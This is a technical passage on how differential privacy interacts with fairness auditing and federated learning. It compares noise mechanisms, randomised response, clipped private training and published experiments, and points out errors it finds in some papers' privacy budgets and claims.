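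"Reliable" here means the auditor would probably draw the right conclusion about which group, if any, the model disadvantages. The estimates could still be far from the full audit's figures. With 1,000 people and a budget of 0.5, between 8% and 63% of them fell inside the full audit's 95% interval, depending on the dataset and the size of the gap. Part of that error comes from using a smaller sample. Zaccour and colleagues also warn against very small budgets when a group is small, as often happens when an audit combines race and sex. The noise changes a count by a similar number of people whatever the group's size, and an error of one person is 0.1 percentage points in a group of 1,000 but 10 points in a group of ten.

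Counts can be enough for a serious investigation. Zaccour and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only counts to examine an algorithm for detecting childcare benefits fraud. Its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination. Organisations sometimes offer *synthetic* records instead, which imitate the statistics of the real ones. In the simulations, synthetic records understated every disparity, and those generated by PrivBayes always indicated parity.

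### Noise on the gap, and smooth sensitivity

A compliance team could instead calculate the exact gap and add noise to it. This requires much more noise, because one person can change a gap far more than they can change a count.

Consider a dataset with only two Black applicants, one approved and one refused. The Black approval rate is 50%. If the refused applicant had been white, it would be 100%. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, including this one, so the noise has to cover a change of

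$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{n-1},$$

even if the real groups have 60 and 40 members. For those groups, changing one person's race moves the gap by at most $1/61 + 1/40$, or 4.1 points. The team cannot simply scale the noise to that figure, because the amount of noise would then depend on the secret data and could itself give something away.

*Smooth sensitivity* is a compromise. It considers datasets in which $k$ people's attributes differ from the real ones, and gives them less weight the more people differ:

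$$S = \max_{0 \le k \le N_0 - 2} e^{-\beta k} \left( \frac{1}{N_1 + k + 1} + \frac{1}{N_0 - k} \right), \qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{6} .$$

$N_0$ is the smaller group. The dataset with two Black applicants is 38 changes away from the real one, so its weight is about 0.002 at a budget of 1. Hamman and colleagues multiply $6S/\varepsilon$ by a draw from a Cauchy distribution and add the result to the gap.

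The table compares the methods for one release at a budget of 1, when the model approves about half of each group. Each figure is the median error.

| Method | Groups of 60 and 40 | Groups of 600 and 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise on the gap, scaled to the worst case | 35 points | 35 points |
| Smooth sensitivity | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| Laplace noise on the two counts | 2.4 points | 0.24 points |

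Smooth sensitivity is a large improvement on worst-case noise once the groups have a few hundred members, but adding noise to the counts and then dividing is about ten times better. Cauchy noise also has very heavy tails. About one draw in 16 is more than ten times the scale, which with groups of 600 and 400 people would make the answer wrong by over 25 points. Hamman and colleagues offer a version with Laplace noise that avoids this but adds a small $\delta$ to the guarantee.

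Their experiments compare smooth sensitivity only with worst-case noise. These are the results for 40 queries about the 100 people from Adult. "Recovered" is the attack's accuracy averaged over the two races, so guessing scores 50%.

| Privacy budget | Average error, smooth | Average error, worst case | Recovered, smooth | Recovered, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 points | 66 points | 55% | 57% |
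| 10 | 1.2 points | 24 points | 49% | 43% |
| 100 | 0.07 points | 2.8 points | 67% | 47% |
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The errors in this table are smaller than the published formulas imply. For 40 queries, ten Black applicants and a total budget of 10, the formulas give a noise scale of about 8.8 for smooth sensitivity and 2.0 for worst-case noise, while the gap cannot exceed 1. Giving every query its own budget of 10 doesn't reproduce the errors either. Under the formulas, smooth sensitivity needs less noise than the worst-case method only when the smaller group has more than about 12 people and more than about $11m/\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the number of queries. Here that would take about 45 Black applicants.

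The experiments still show that exact answers exposed everyone and that noise brought this particular attack's performance close to guessing. This result is weaker than a privacy guarantee, and a privacy budget of 100 guarantees practically nothing, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{100}$.

### How the budget adds up over rounds

If an auditor publishes one noisy gap with a privacy budget of 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any given result by a factor of up to $e^{0.1}$. Each further gap with fresh noise can contribute the same factor, so after $T$ releases the factors multiply to $e^{0.1T}$ and the budgets add. A hundred releases use a budget of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. Accepting a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ permits a tighter calculation that gives a total budget of about 5.9, which is still a weak guarantee.

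Alternatively, the auditor can fix the total in advance. A total of 1 over 100 rounds leaves 0.01 for each, so the noise on every count has a scale of 100 people. Noise of that size is negligible in a group of 400,000 but makes the count useless in a group of 40.

*PCKV* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in PrivKVM, an earlier scheme for collecting data from phones. PrivKVM estimates an average over several rounds, each of which removes some of the bias. But the rounds share one privacy budget, so when there are many rounds, each gets very little of it, and the noise grows faster than the bias shrinks.

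The easiest way to limit what a fairness audit reveals about individuals is to publish fewer gaps. A federation that only has to show that its finished model is fair needs one release. If the training method uses the gap in every round, the privacy budget has to cover every round, including those whose gaps the server sees but the parties never publish. Noise that the parties add during training does not protect the people in the test data, only those in the training data.

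### Randomised response

Adding noise to the result requires someone, or a secure protocol, to calculate the true result first. With *randomised response*, people randomly alter their own answers, so nobody else has the true ones.

*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives a version with two coins. Each person tosses the first coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss the second coin and say "female" for heads and "male" for tails. A woman therefore says "female" with probability 0.75 and a man with probability 0.25, a ratio of 3, so the privacy budget is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Anyone can plausibly deny their answer. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, argue that this deniability also makes people from stigmatised groups less likely to lie.

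The altered answers shrink the observed gap. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and the model selects 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Of the people who say "female", 75% are women and 25% are men, so their selection rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. For those who say "male", it is 0.45. The observed gap is therefore 0.10, and the auditor has to divide it by 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 to recover the true gap of 0.20.

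That shortcut works only for groups of equal size. If 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, about 300 will say they do, and only 75 of those answers will be true. With the same selection rates of 60% for the minority and 40% for everyone else, the observed gap is about 0.04 instead of 0.20. The auditor should correct the counts instead. If a share $q$ of answers is true, $N$ people answer and $N'_A$ of them say they belong to group $A$, the estimated size of the group is

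$$\hat{N}_A = \frac{N'_A - (1 - q) N}{2q - 1} .$$

Here that is (300 − 250)/0.5 = 100. The same formula, applied only to the people the model selected, estimates how many of them belong to the minority. The model selected 420 people, of whom about 135 claim to belong, so the estimate is (135 − 105)/0.5 = 60. The corrected selection rate is 60/100, as it should be.

The correction removes the bias but magnifies the noise. With 1,000 people, the estimated size of the minority has a standard error of 27 people. Adding Laplace noise to the true count, with the same privacy budget, would give a standard deviation of 1.3 people.

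Each person must toss only once and give the same answer in every measurement. With new tosses each time, a woman would say "female" about 75 times over 100 rounds and a man about 25 times, so anyone who saw the answers could tell them apart. Repeating one answer also lets the auditor measure any number of gaps without using more of the privacy budget, which is the main advantage of adding noise at the source.

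With more than two groups, a person can give the true answer with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon + g - 1)$, where $g$ is the number of groups, and otherwise pick one of the other groups at random. Alternatively, the person can write the answer as a row of zeros with a single 1 and flip each digit at random. According to *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (2022), flipping digits is typically more accurate for privacy budgets $\varepsilon$ below 1, and the first method is more accurate for budgets above $\ln g$.

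About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a survey. LinkedIn randomly changes some of these answers, using a privacy budget of 4.5, before combining them with estimates for other members based on surname and location. With six categories, 5.26% of the answers change. The system also slightly lowers the most confident estimates so that near-certain values don't reveal who answered the survey. Meta instead adds noise to the totals. LinkedIn argues that altering the inputs gives stronger protection because it happens before any calculation.

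A privacy budget of 4.5 gives weak protection by itself, as the paper acknowledges, and LinkedIn relies mainly on encryption and on deleting the data after each run. Its design also forbids storing the altered answers. This seems to imply that each run alters the answers again, in which case two runs together use a budget of 9.

Even this small amount of noise matters for small groups. It makes about 1% of the people outside each group report belonging to it, so if a group makes up 1% of respondents, more than half of the answers naming it come from people outside it.

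### Juarez and Korolova's mechanisms

Randomising only the group in a report is not enough if someone can infer the group from the accuracy reported with it. For example, if a phone's keyboard works badly for one group, a report of low accuracy suggests that the owner belongs to that group. Juarez and Korolova therefore randomise both the group and the accuracy.

Each phone has a group and a performance value $v$ between −1 and 1, such as the model's accuracy on that phone's data. They measure the difference between the groups' average values, counting every phone equally regardless of how much data it has. For two groups, one of their mechanisms, here called the sign version, works as follows.

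1. The phone keeps its true group with probability $a = e^{\varepsilon_1}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon_1})$ and otherwise switches to the other group.
2. If it switched, it replaces $v$ with 0.
3. It turns the value into +1 with probability $(1 + v)/2$ and otherwise into −1. A value of 0.6 becomes +1 in 80% of cases, so the average is still 0.6.
4. It keeps that sign with probability $b = e^{\varepsilon_2}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon_2})$ and otherwise reverses it.
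5. It sends the group and the sign.

The Laplace version replaces steps 3 and 4 with Laplace noise of scale $2/\varepsilon_2$ on the value. Phones that switched groups may use a different scale, $k/\varepsilon_2$.

The server adds up the values $v'$ that it receives from phones claiming to belong to group $G$. If the group really has $n$ members, the estimates of its average are

$$\tilde{m}_G^{\text{sign}} = \frac{1}{a(2b - 1)\,n} \sum v', \qquad \tilde{m}_G^{\text{Laplace}} = \frac{1}{a\,n} \sum v' .$$

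Phones that switched contribute zero on average because of step 2. Dividing by $a$ corrects for the members who left the group, and dividing by $2b - 1$ corrects for the reversed signs. Suppose a group has 10,000 members with an average of 0.6, and both $a$ and $b$ are 0.75. The expected sum is 10,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2,250, and dividing by 0.75 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 3,750 gives back 0.6.

The server needs to know $n$. If it assumes 15,000 members instead of 10,000, it will estimate the average as 0.4. It can avoid this error by estimating $n$ from the reported groups, as with ordinary randomised response. Juarez and Korolova say that an error of up to 50% in the assumed group sizes makes little difference when the groups are balanced, which is true of their formula for the noise but not of the estimate.

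### Checking the privacy budgets

Juarez and Korolova's Theorem 5 states that the sign version has a total budget of $\max(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2)$, which is too low. For example, if $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_2 = \ln 3$, then $a$ and $b$ are both 0.75. A phone in group A with $v = 1$ sends "A, +1" with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. A phone in group B sends the same message only if it switches and then draws +1 at random, which has probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The ratio of these probabilities is 4.5, but the theorem allows at most 3.

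The mistake is in one of the four cases in the appendix proof. For two phones in different groups, when the message names the first phone's group, the proof correctly derives a ratio of

$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \cdot \frac{2 e^{\varepsilon_2}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon_2}},$$

and then states that this is at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$. But the fraction is greater than 1 unless $\varepsilon_2 = 0$. The other three cases hold, and so do the estimators and the formulas for their variance. Only the budget is wrong. The correct one, for two groups, is

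$$\varepsilon = \max\left( \varepsilon_2,\ \varepsilon_1 + \ln \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\varepsilon_2}} \right),$$

which *PCKV* had already proved for the scheme that Juarez and Korolova adapted. The best division of a total budget $\varepsilon$ is then $\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_1 = \ln((e^\varepsilon + 1)/2)$, instead of $\varepsilon$ for both.

The proof for the Laplace version covers only $k = 2$, where every phone uses the same scale and the budget is $\max(\varepsilon_2, \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2/2)$. Juarez and Korolova's table uses other values of $k$ to reduce the noise. Extreme values are then much more common among phones with the larger scale, and no finite budget covers this case because the further out a value is, the more strongly it indicates whether the phone switched.

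The next table shows the budget needed to keep the error under one percentage point with 99% probability, for two groups of equal size. The corrected figures use the valid budget formulas and the paper's variance formulas.

| People | Sign version, printed | Sign version, corrected | Laplace version, printed | Laplace version, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Impossible | Impossible | 6.32 | 6.43 |
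| 10 million | 1.86 | 2.06 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| 100 million | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 1 billion | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

So with ten million people, the Laplace version needs a budget of about 2.56 or a little less. At that budget, a phone's message can be up to 13 times as likely under one combination of group and value as under another. The sign version needs a smaller budget, even after the correction, but its original settings for a budget of 1.86 actually give 2.41. With fewer than four million people, no budget gets the sign version to one point, because turning values into signs also adds noise.

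These requirements are very cautious because they come from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and so allows for errors of ten standard deviations. A sum over millions of phones is close to normally distributed, so 2.6 standard deviations are enough. About 660,000 people would then give the same precision as the table's ten million.

A simulation supports this. Juarez and Korolova took movement-sensor data from older people, trained a model to detect when someone was lying down, and found a true positive rate of 89% for men and 72% for women. They then simulated ten million phones with similar results. At a nominal budget of 1, both versions had an average error of 0.08 points, while the theoretical limits were about 0.9 and 1.2 points. (For the sign version, the real budget was 1.38.)

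The error is much larger for small groups, and Juarez and Korolova report that it grows rapidly for groups that make up less than 1% of the phones. This happens because phones from the majority switch into the small group and add their noise to it. With ten million phones and a privacy budget of 2.46, the Laplace version measures the gap between two groups of equal size with a standard error of 0.1 points. If one group makes up 1% of the phones, its average has a standard error of about 2.3 points. At 0.1%, the standard error is about 22 points, even though the group has 10,000 members.

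### Choosing where to add the noise

Adding noise to the totals gives an error roughly proportional to $1/N_0$, where $N_0$ is the size of the smaller group. Randomised response gives an error roughly proportional to $\sqrt{N}/N_0$, where $N$ is the number of people in the whole audit, because everyone's noise can end up in the smaller group's total. The table gives the standard error that the noise adds to the smaller group's selection rate, assuming one release, a budget of 1 that protects only the sensitive attribute, and a selection rate of about 50%.

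| People in the audit | Smaller group | Noise on the totals | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.25 points | 3.8 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 point | 48 points |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 million | 5 million | Under 0.001 points | 0.03 points |

Hospitals should add noise to the totals. They already know their patients' sex, so hiding it from them is pointless, and they rarely have enough patients for randomised response. If they do not trust the server, each can add a small share of the noise to its own counts before secure aggregation. The same applies to a bank whose compliance team already has applicants' race.

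Randomised response suits phones, or any setting where people will not give their true attribute to anyone. It needs at least hundreds of thousands of people, and preferably millions, with every group making up well over 1% of them. For smaller groups, adding people reduces the error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. An auditor studying such a group needs either an organisation that its members trust with their true answers, or a protocol that lets them contribute to a noisy total without revealing their own answers.

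Either choice can change with the number of releases. Publishing a gap for each of 100 rounds under the same total privacy budget multiplies the error from noise on the totals by 100. For the group of 100 people, the error rises from 1 point to 100 points. If the decisions are not secret, people can randomise their answers once and reuse them, which avoids that increase. Juarez and Korolova's mechanisms do not avoid it, because each new model produces a new performance value on every phone, and that value also needs protection.

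## How differentially private training changes the gaps

Adding noise to a published gap protects the people in the test data, but not the people whose records trained the model. Those people also need protection because a model can reveal whether a particular record was used to train it. The parties can protect them by training the model with differential privacy, but this changes the model and can change how well it works for each group.

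### Clipping and noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes the local training step of federated averaging so that no single patient has much influence on the weights.

1. A hospital draws a random batch of $B$ patients and computes the gradient $g_i$ of the model's error for each patient separately.
2. It *clips* every gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$, which means shortening it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
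3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise $z$, with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every coordinate.
4. It divides the result by $B$ and moves the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B} \left( \sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z \right).$$

After clipping, adding or removing one patient changes the sum by at most $C$, so noise proportional to $C$ can hide any patient. Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, but the hospitals can use and share the trained model without reducing it further. On phones, the guarantee usually covers everything one person contributes, so the method clips each phone's whole update instead.

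A gradient is longer when the model's error is larger, and the error is usually larger for people who differ from most of the training data. Suppose a batch has 80 patients from a majority, each with a gradient of length 0.8, and 20 from a minority, each with a gradient of length 4 in the opposite direction. Without clipping, the minority's gradients add up to a length of 80 and the majority's to 64, so the step improves the model for the minority. Clipping each gradient to a length of at most 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but shortens the minority's to a quarter of their length. The minority's total falls to 20 while the majority's stays at 64, so the step favours the majority.

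Noise is a further problem for very small groups. If the batch contains two members of a group, their combined pull after clipping is at most 2, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 1 when $\sigma = 1$. The 80 majority patients have a combined pull of 64 against the same noise. Raising the limit to 4 would restore the minority's influence but make the noise four times as large. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that give each group its own clipping limit. These methods help in experiments but don't guarantee any particular level of fairness, and the noise must still be scaled to the highest limit to give everyone the same protection.

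Unequal group sizes are only one cause of the harm. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022) warn in *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* that people often wrongly blame it on unbalanced data. In the example, clipping would cut the minority's share of the total pull from 83% to 56% even if the batch had 50 patients from each group.

### Why a guarantee of fairness can leave only useless models

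Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, reported that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates, even for an algorithm that knows the population's full distribution. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof and proved a stronger result. If an algorithm satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ and always produces an approximately fair model, it can produce only *constant* models, which give everyone the same answer. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

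The proof is short.

1. Suppose the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ has some chance of producing model $h$ from dataset $D$. If $D'$ differs from $D$ in one record, differential privacy requires $\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) = h] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') = h]$. The left side is above zero, so the right side must be too.
2. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other. The algorithm therefore has some chance of producing $h$ from every dataset.
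3. Since the algorithm never produces an unfair model, $h$ must be fair on every dataset.
4. If $h$ is not constant, some woman and some man get different answers. Say $h$ flags the man and not the woman. Now take a dataset in which every woman has her features, every man has his, and some people of each sex have glaucoma. The model flags all the men and none of the women, so every group gap is 1. This contradicts step 3.

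Agarwal states the argument for whole distributions and notes that it also holds for finite training sets. Cummings and colleagues had tried to reach the contradiction in a single step, by constructing a neighbouring dataset on which $h$ has unequal true positive rates. Agarwal points out that both rates in their construction equal 1, so $h$ is still fair on that dataset.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

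- $\delta$ is exactly zero.
- The algorithm produces a fair model on every run, with no exceptions.
- The guarantee covers every conceivable dataset, including one in which all the women have identical images.
- Neighbouring datasets may differ in any part of a record, including features and labels.
- The model gives a definite yes or no.

The last assumption matters least. If a model could give each person a probability and the fairness limit were 0.05, the same construction would show that no woman's probability could differ from any man's by more than 0.05. The model's predictions could then vary, but too little for it to be of much use.

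The theorem does not depend on the size of the privacy budget. It holds even for a budget of 1,000, which provides no meaningful privacy, because the proof uses only whether a probability is zero. It therefore gives no reason to expect the gap to grow as the noise increases. Such a result also does not always require privacy. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) constructs distributions on which every model that satisfies exact equal opportunity is no more accurate than a constant one.

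### Ways around the theorem

Cummings and colleagues gave one way out in the same paper: an algorithm that is private, accurate and approximately fair *with high probability*. As Ferry and colleagues describe it, the algorithm gives each candidate model a score $s(h)$, the sum of its error and its unfairness, and then picks a model at random with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left( - \frac{\varepsilon \, s(h)}{2 \Delta} \right),$$

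where $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change the score. If $\Delta = 0.01$ and the budget is 1, a model whose score is lower by 0.2 is about 22,000 times as likely. Unfair models keep a positive probability, as the proof requires, but it can be tiny. Scoring every candidate is impractical for most kinds of model, so Cummings and colleagues also give a faster algorithm.

Allowing a small positive $\delta$ breaks the chain in step 2, because a model with probability up to $\delta$ on one dataset may have probability zero on the next. Ferry and colleagues report a remark by Cummings and colleagues that the impossibility still applies because $\delta$ is so small. This is true only of models that are close to being unfair. If changing $k$ records would make $h$ break the fairness limit, applying the definition $k$ times gives

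$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) = h] \le \delta \, \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this limits the probability to at most 0.00001 when $k = 1$ and 0.13 when $k = 10$. The limit exceeds 1 when $k \geq 13$, so it no longer restricts the probability. It therefore allows a model that stays fair whichever dozen records change. That condition is realistic for a large hospital network but not for a group of ten patients.

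*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) uses this weaker guarantee and protects only the sensitive attribute. One of its two algorithms adjusts a finished model's decisions by group, so it needs to know each person's group at prediction time. The other builds fairness into training and doesn't need the group at prediction time. The paper shows that the trade-offs between privacy, fairness and accuracy can be milder when the model is allowed to use the group at prediction time.

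The theorem can still apply when only the sensitive attribute is protected. If features and labels are fixed, neighbouring datasets differ only in patients' recorded sex. For any non-constant model that ignores sex, one possible dataset records every flagged patient as a man and everyone else as a woman, giving a demographic parity gap of 1. But a model that flags exactly the patients with glaucoma has no equalised odds gap however sex is recorded, so at least one useful model remains possible.

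*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) studies training when the learner sees only randomly altered demographic attributes. Secure computation of the kind Kilbertus and colleagues proposed hides the attributes during training but does not stop the finished model from leaking them.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove in *How unfair is private learning?* that when data has a long tail of small subpopulations, an algorithm cannot be private, accurate overall and accurate on the minority subpopulations all at once. Private training can hardly respond to a pattern that appears in only two records, since at a privacy budget of 0.1 those records can change the probability of producing any given model by at most 22%. Sanyal and colleagues also show that accepting lower overall accuracy can give good fairness under strict privacy.

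### How far noise can move a gap

The impossibility results rely on extreme datasets. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, instead calculate how much a group's treatment can differ between a private model and the best non-private one.

The argument uses the *confidence margin*, which is the model's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. When noise moves the weights a given distance, each person's margin can change by only a limited amount. If a patient's margin is 0.5 and the noise can change it by at most 0.1, the model still classifies her correctly. The noise can change predictions only for people with small margins, so few predictions will change in a group about which the model is confident.

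Let $F_k$ measure how group $k$ is treated compared with everyone. For a model with $p$ weights and $n$ training records, with probability at least $1 - \zeta$,

$$\left| F_k(h^{\text{priv}}) - F_k(h^*) \right| \le \frac{\chi_k \Lambda \sqrt{32\, p \ln(1.25/\delta) \ln(2/\zeta)}}{\mu\, n\, \varepsilon} .$$

Here $\chi_k$ is small when margins are large, $\Lambda$ limits the length of the gradients, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the training error rises away from its minimum. (The published theorem has an extra factor $L$, which does not follow from combining its two steps.) Doubling the number of records halves the bound, apart from a small effect if $\delta$ depends on $n$, and quadrupling the number of weights doubles it.

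Mangold and colleagues computed the bound for logistic regression at a budget of 1, with sex as the sensitive attribute and 99% probability.

| Dataset | Training records | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 182,339 | 0.1044 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Folktables (US census) | 1,498,050 | 0.0017 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |

These figures average the comparisons of each sex with the whole population, so the demographic parity gap between women and men could change by up to twice as much, or about 0.195 on CelebA and 0.005 on Folktables. Across 100 private models trained at each setting, the actual changes followed the predicted trend but were much smaller than the bound.

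The bound is too loose to help small federations. With the 10,000 patients of the three eye hospitals in the opening example and otherwise the same conditions as CelebA, it would exceed 1. It also assumes a type of training problem with a single best solution, which excludes most neural networks. It covers only private training that doesn't clip gradients, so it doesn't rule out the harm in the clipping example. And it limits only the change in fairness, so if the non-private model is unfair, the private one can be unfair too.

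The bound works in both directions, so it could also be useful in auditing. An owner who cannot share a model could give an auditor a noisy private copy. The auditor could measure the copy's gap exactly, then use the bound to calculate an upper limit on the original's gap.

### What happened in experiments

In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov drew attention to unequal losses of accuracy. According to Ferry and colleagues, the three researchers used clipping and noise to train image and language models, both on pooled data and in federated learning. Accuracy fell more for under-represented groups, such as darker-skinned people in facial recognition, and fell most for the classes that ordinary models already handled worst. Later studies found unequal losses even with slightly unbalanced data and weak privacy guarantees.

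A method called PATE caused smaller disparities at similar privacy levels. It trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, adds noise to their votes on labels for public data, and trains a final model on the resulting labels. Hospitals could each train one teacher if they had suitable public images.

*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the training objective matters by measuring the difference in accuracy between the best-off and worst-off groups. Ordinary training minimises the average error, while *worst-group* training minimises the error of whichever group has the highest. One task was to predict hair colour from about 163,000 CelebA images, of which 1,387 showed the smallest group, blond men.

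The table shows their results alongside those of Pannekoek and Spigler, who trained neural networks on the Adult census data and measured the demographic parity gap. Watson (2026) reproduces the Adult results in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*. The private models have privacy budgets of 0.99 on CelebA and 0.1 on Adult.

| Dataset | Training | Not private: accuracy, gap | Private: accuracy, gap |
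|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 95.4%, 0.556 | 93.2%, 0.770 |
| CelebA | Worst-group | 95.3%, 0.514 | 87.3%, 0.056 |
| Adult | Ordinary | 84.1%, 0.131 | 84.0%, 0.136 |
| Adult | Demographic parity penalty | 79.3%, 0.057 | 83.0%, 0.048 |

On CelebA, differential privacy widened the gap under ordinary training but cut it from 0.514 to 0.056 under worst-group training. The reduction came at least partly from better accuracy for the worst-off group. A gap of 0.514 means that group's accuracy was below 49%, while a gap of 0.056 with an overall accuracy of 87.3% means it was above 81%. Hansen and colleagues think the noise acts as regularisation, which keeps the model from memorising the few examples in small groups.

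Private worst-group training did not work everywhere. In a task of predicting share-price volatility from 559 recordings of company earnings calls, it raised the gap from 0.221 to 0.421. On a set of US product reviews, it lowered the performance score from 0.899 to 0.342, compared with a drop from 0.894 to 0.666 under ordinary private training.

On Adult, private training increased the gap by 0.005, which is smaller than the variation between runs, although Watson describes the model as less fair. A private logistic regression with a fairness correction achieved a gap of 0.003, but its accuracy was 74.9%. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about as accurate.

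### FedPF: privacy and fairness in federated training

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FedPF*, tested a method that protects only the sensitive attribute. Six Raspberry Pi computers acted as the parties and a laptop as the server. In each round:

1. Each party alters its people's attributes by randomised response.
2. It trains a model in which the cost of a mistake depends on the person's true label and altered group.
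3. The server averages the models and raises the costs for groups whose gap exceeds a limit.

Randomised response can keep this process from detecting a gap. In the earlier two-coin example, a true gap of 0.20 was measured as 0.10, so a server with a limit of 0.10 would not correct it. The published algorithm does not adjust for this shrinkage, which is worse at smaller privacy budgets. It also randomises the attributes again for each batch, so the privacy loss adds up to as much as five times the stated budget over five rounds.

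The results on Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute, fit this explanation. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the best alternative is whichever other method had the smallest gap at that budget.

| Privacy budget | FedPF accuracy | FedPF gap | Federated averaging gap | Best alternative's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.2% | 0.711 | 0.853 | 0.656 |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 0.715 | 0.847 | 0.667 |
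| 1 | 83.8% | 0.690 | 0.830 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 84.1% | 0.396 | 0.881 | 0.783 |
| 100 | 84.5% | 0.368 | 0.901 | 0.827 |

FedPF reduced the gap substantially only at budgets of 10 and 100, which guarantee very little privacy. At the two strictest budgets it had the second-smallest gap, although the abstract describes it as having the lowest discrimination even under strict privacy. Most of its gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the small differences in the first three rows mean little. Some of the alternatives were designed to add noise to whole model updates, which protects more than the attribute, so the same budget may not provide the same protection across methods. The paper's headline figure, a 42.9% reduction in discrimination, comes from a test on credit card data without privacy protection.

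Sun and colleagues also report that moderate fairness constraints improve accuracy and stricter ones reduce it. But the experiment they cite varied the privacy budget and kept the fairness limit fixed at 0.1. As the budget grew, the model's loss first fell and then rose. They suggest that the fairness constraint prevents overfitting. Another possible explanation is that larger budgets reveal the true gap, so the constraint starts to take effect and reduces accuracy. Testing their claim would require varying the fairness limit and measuring accuracy at each value.

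Their theorem doesn't settle the question either, because its lower and upper bounds on the error contradict each other when the fairness limit is very strict. As that limit approaches zero, the lower bound grows indefinitely but the upper bound does not.

*Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (Galli, Jung and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a more favourable result for privacy. Its server clusters parties by their noisy model weights and trains a separate model for each cluster. The method uses *metric privacy*, which makes similar models hard to tell apart but gives less protection when models differ widely. It needs no clipping, so a party with unusual data gives up some privacy instead of having its update shortened. The cluster models had much better group fairness than one ordinary global model. That comparison changes both the privacy method and the number of models, so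 it does not show that the noise itself improved fairness.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. In the earlier hospital example, 300 of 1,000 women have glaucoma, and the model flags 240 of them along with 70 healthy women. Suppose that after private training it flags 200 women with glaucoma and 110 healthy women, while the men's results stay the same. The model still flags 310 women, so the demographic parity gap does not change. But its true positive rate for women falls from 80% to 67%, which creates an equal opportunity gap of 13 points. The Adult results are for demographic parity, while the early studies and Hansen and colleagues compared accuracy, so private training could have harmed one group on Adult without changing the reported gap.

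The groups also differ in size. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA images, while women make up a third of the people in the Adult dataset.

Even two studies of the same dataset can use very different models. Mangold and colleagues applied logistic regression to 38 recorded attributes of each CelebA photograph, such as facial features, and added noise to the finished weights. Hansen and colleagues trained a neural network on the images themselves, with clipping and noise at every training step. The bound from the first study does not apply to the larger gap in the second.

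A hospital network therefore cannot assume that private training will widen its gaps, or that a reassuring result from another field will apply to its models. It can train one private and one non-private model on the same data and compare their error rates for each group. If it publishes the comparison, it needs to protect the privacy of the non-private model's results separately.

### When fairness puts the smaller group's privacy at risk

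Making a model fairer can also make it less private. In a *membership inference attack*, someone tests whether a model was trained on a particular record, for example by checking whether its prediction for that record is unusually confident. A successful attack could reveal that a person was a patient at a glaucoma clinic. In federated learning, every party receives the model, so any of them could attempt the attack.

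Ferry and colleagues' survey reports experiments by Chang and Shokri in which fairness constraints raised this risk most for the disadvantaged group. The constraint forces the model to fit a small group as closely as a large one, so each member of the small group has more influence on the model, which may memorise some of them. The more unfair the original model was, the more unequal the risk became. Another analysis in the survey found that fairness constraints sometimes reduced the difference in risk between groups, and sometimes increased it or created a new one. In that analysis, the risk differs between groups exactly when the model's outputs on training data and new data differ more for one group than for another.

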